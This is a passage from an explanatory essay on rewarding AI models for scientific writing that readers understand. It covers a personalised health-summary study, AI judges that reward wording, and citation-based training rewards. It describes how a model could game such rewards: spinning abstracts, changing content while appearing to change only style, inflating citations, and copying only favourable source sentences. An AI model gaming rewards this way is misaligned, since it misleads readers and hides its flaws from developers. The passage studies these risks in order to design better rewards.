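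A writer could then mention the main outcome in a subordinate clause and devote the rest of the abstract to sleep. Asking readers what the trial found would show whether they noticed the main outcome.

### Better understanding and less reliable explanations

A study of plain-language health summaries suggests that rewarding comprehension also has risks. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 Americans without medical training read summaries of six research reviews. Experts wrote the summaries of the first three. For the other three, participants asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary tailored to their questions.

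Average comprehension rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.21 to 1.39). Scores rose for 27 people and fell for 13, mostly by a single point. Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine aspects of quality, including how faithful they seemed. But these ratings were almost unrelated to comprehension, so a reward based on them might not have improved understanding. Participants always saw the expert summaries first, and the two kinds also differed in length, style and whether participants could ask questions, so the study can't show that personalisation caused the gain.

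Chan and colleagues tested safety on other summaries, which five language models personalised using readers' profiles or earlier requests. Nearly all of GPT-4o's statements about the research itself still matched the source, scoring 0.92 to 0.94 compared with 0.95 without personalisation. The explanations it added were less reliable, with a factuality score of 0.67 without personalisation and 0.52 to 0.61 with it, depending on the method. GPT-5.2 showed a similar decline. The factuality scores depend on whether five retrieved passages supported each explanation, so some correct explanations may have been counted as unsupported.

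A check against the paper alone would therefore have missed most of the decline, because the paper doesn't contain the background a lay reader needs. Personalisation can also reinforce prejudice. When the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, received a reader's profile as a first-person story, 6.5% of its summaries introduced or strengthened biased framing about a protected group, although neither GPT model did this. These models were prompted, not trained on comprehension. A developer who trained a model on comprehension would need to check the explanations it added against outside sources.

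### Discounting gains from wording

A developer can measure how much a judge rewards wording by comparing its scores for differently worded versions of a paper with the same content, then subtract that amount from the judge's score. The versions could be Qiu and colleagues' counterfactual abstracts or plain-style rewrites like those suggested earlier for Scientific Thinker's ideas.

Rewarding the score a text receives after a plain rewrite works best for a system that also chooses ideas or runs experiments. Suppose a judge scores a bold proposal 7 and a restrained one 6, but scores them 5.5 and 6 after both are rewritten plainly. Rewarding the second set of scores would favour the restrained proposal, because the judge rates its idea higher when both have the same style.

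For a system that only writes up finished results, subtracting every gain from presentation would leave nothing to reward, not even clarity. Testing readers' understanding as well would show which gains to keep. With invented numbers for the back-pain trial:

| Version | AI reviewer's score | Readers who correctly say whether the drug beat placebo on pain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reference | 5.5 | 70% |
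| Clearer wording | 6.5 | 85% |
| Spun | 7.0 | 30% |

The AI reviewer gives the spun version a higher score. But if the developer counts a gain over the reference only when understanding also improves, the clearer version earns 1 point and the spun one earns nothing.

A writer could game this comparison by changing content while appearing to change only style. Wu and colleagues' rewordings showed that the developer can't assume a pair matches in content. A plain rewrite of the spun abstract would still leave out the main outcome unless the rewriting model had the full results.

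### Use in training on scientific text

Researchers have begun to include evidence in the rewards for models that produce or analyse scientific text. *OUTLINEFORGE* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to scientific writing, using a reward meant to capture factuality and correct citations, among other qualities. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes models trained to write peer reviews and rebuttals, with a reward for citations that match real sources. The reward penalises outputs with more than 3.5 citations per source, because a model could otherwise inflate its apparent evidence by citing the same few sources repeatedly.

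*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) combines a gate with a reward for the share of a model's reasoning that can be traced to the source text. Its tasks involve finding claims and evidence in scientific arguments, not writing papers. A model trained to write papers with such a reward could raise its score by copying sentences from the source, and it could copy only the favourable ones.

All three rewards concern whether what a model writes is supported. Training a model to write papers that leave readers with accurate beliefs is still a proposal, as is the scheme above for discounting gains that come from wording.
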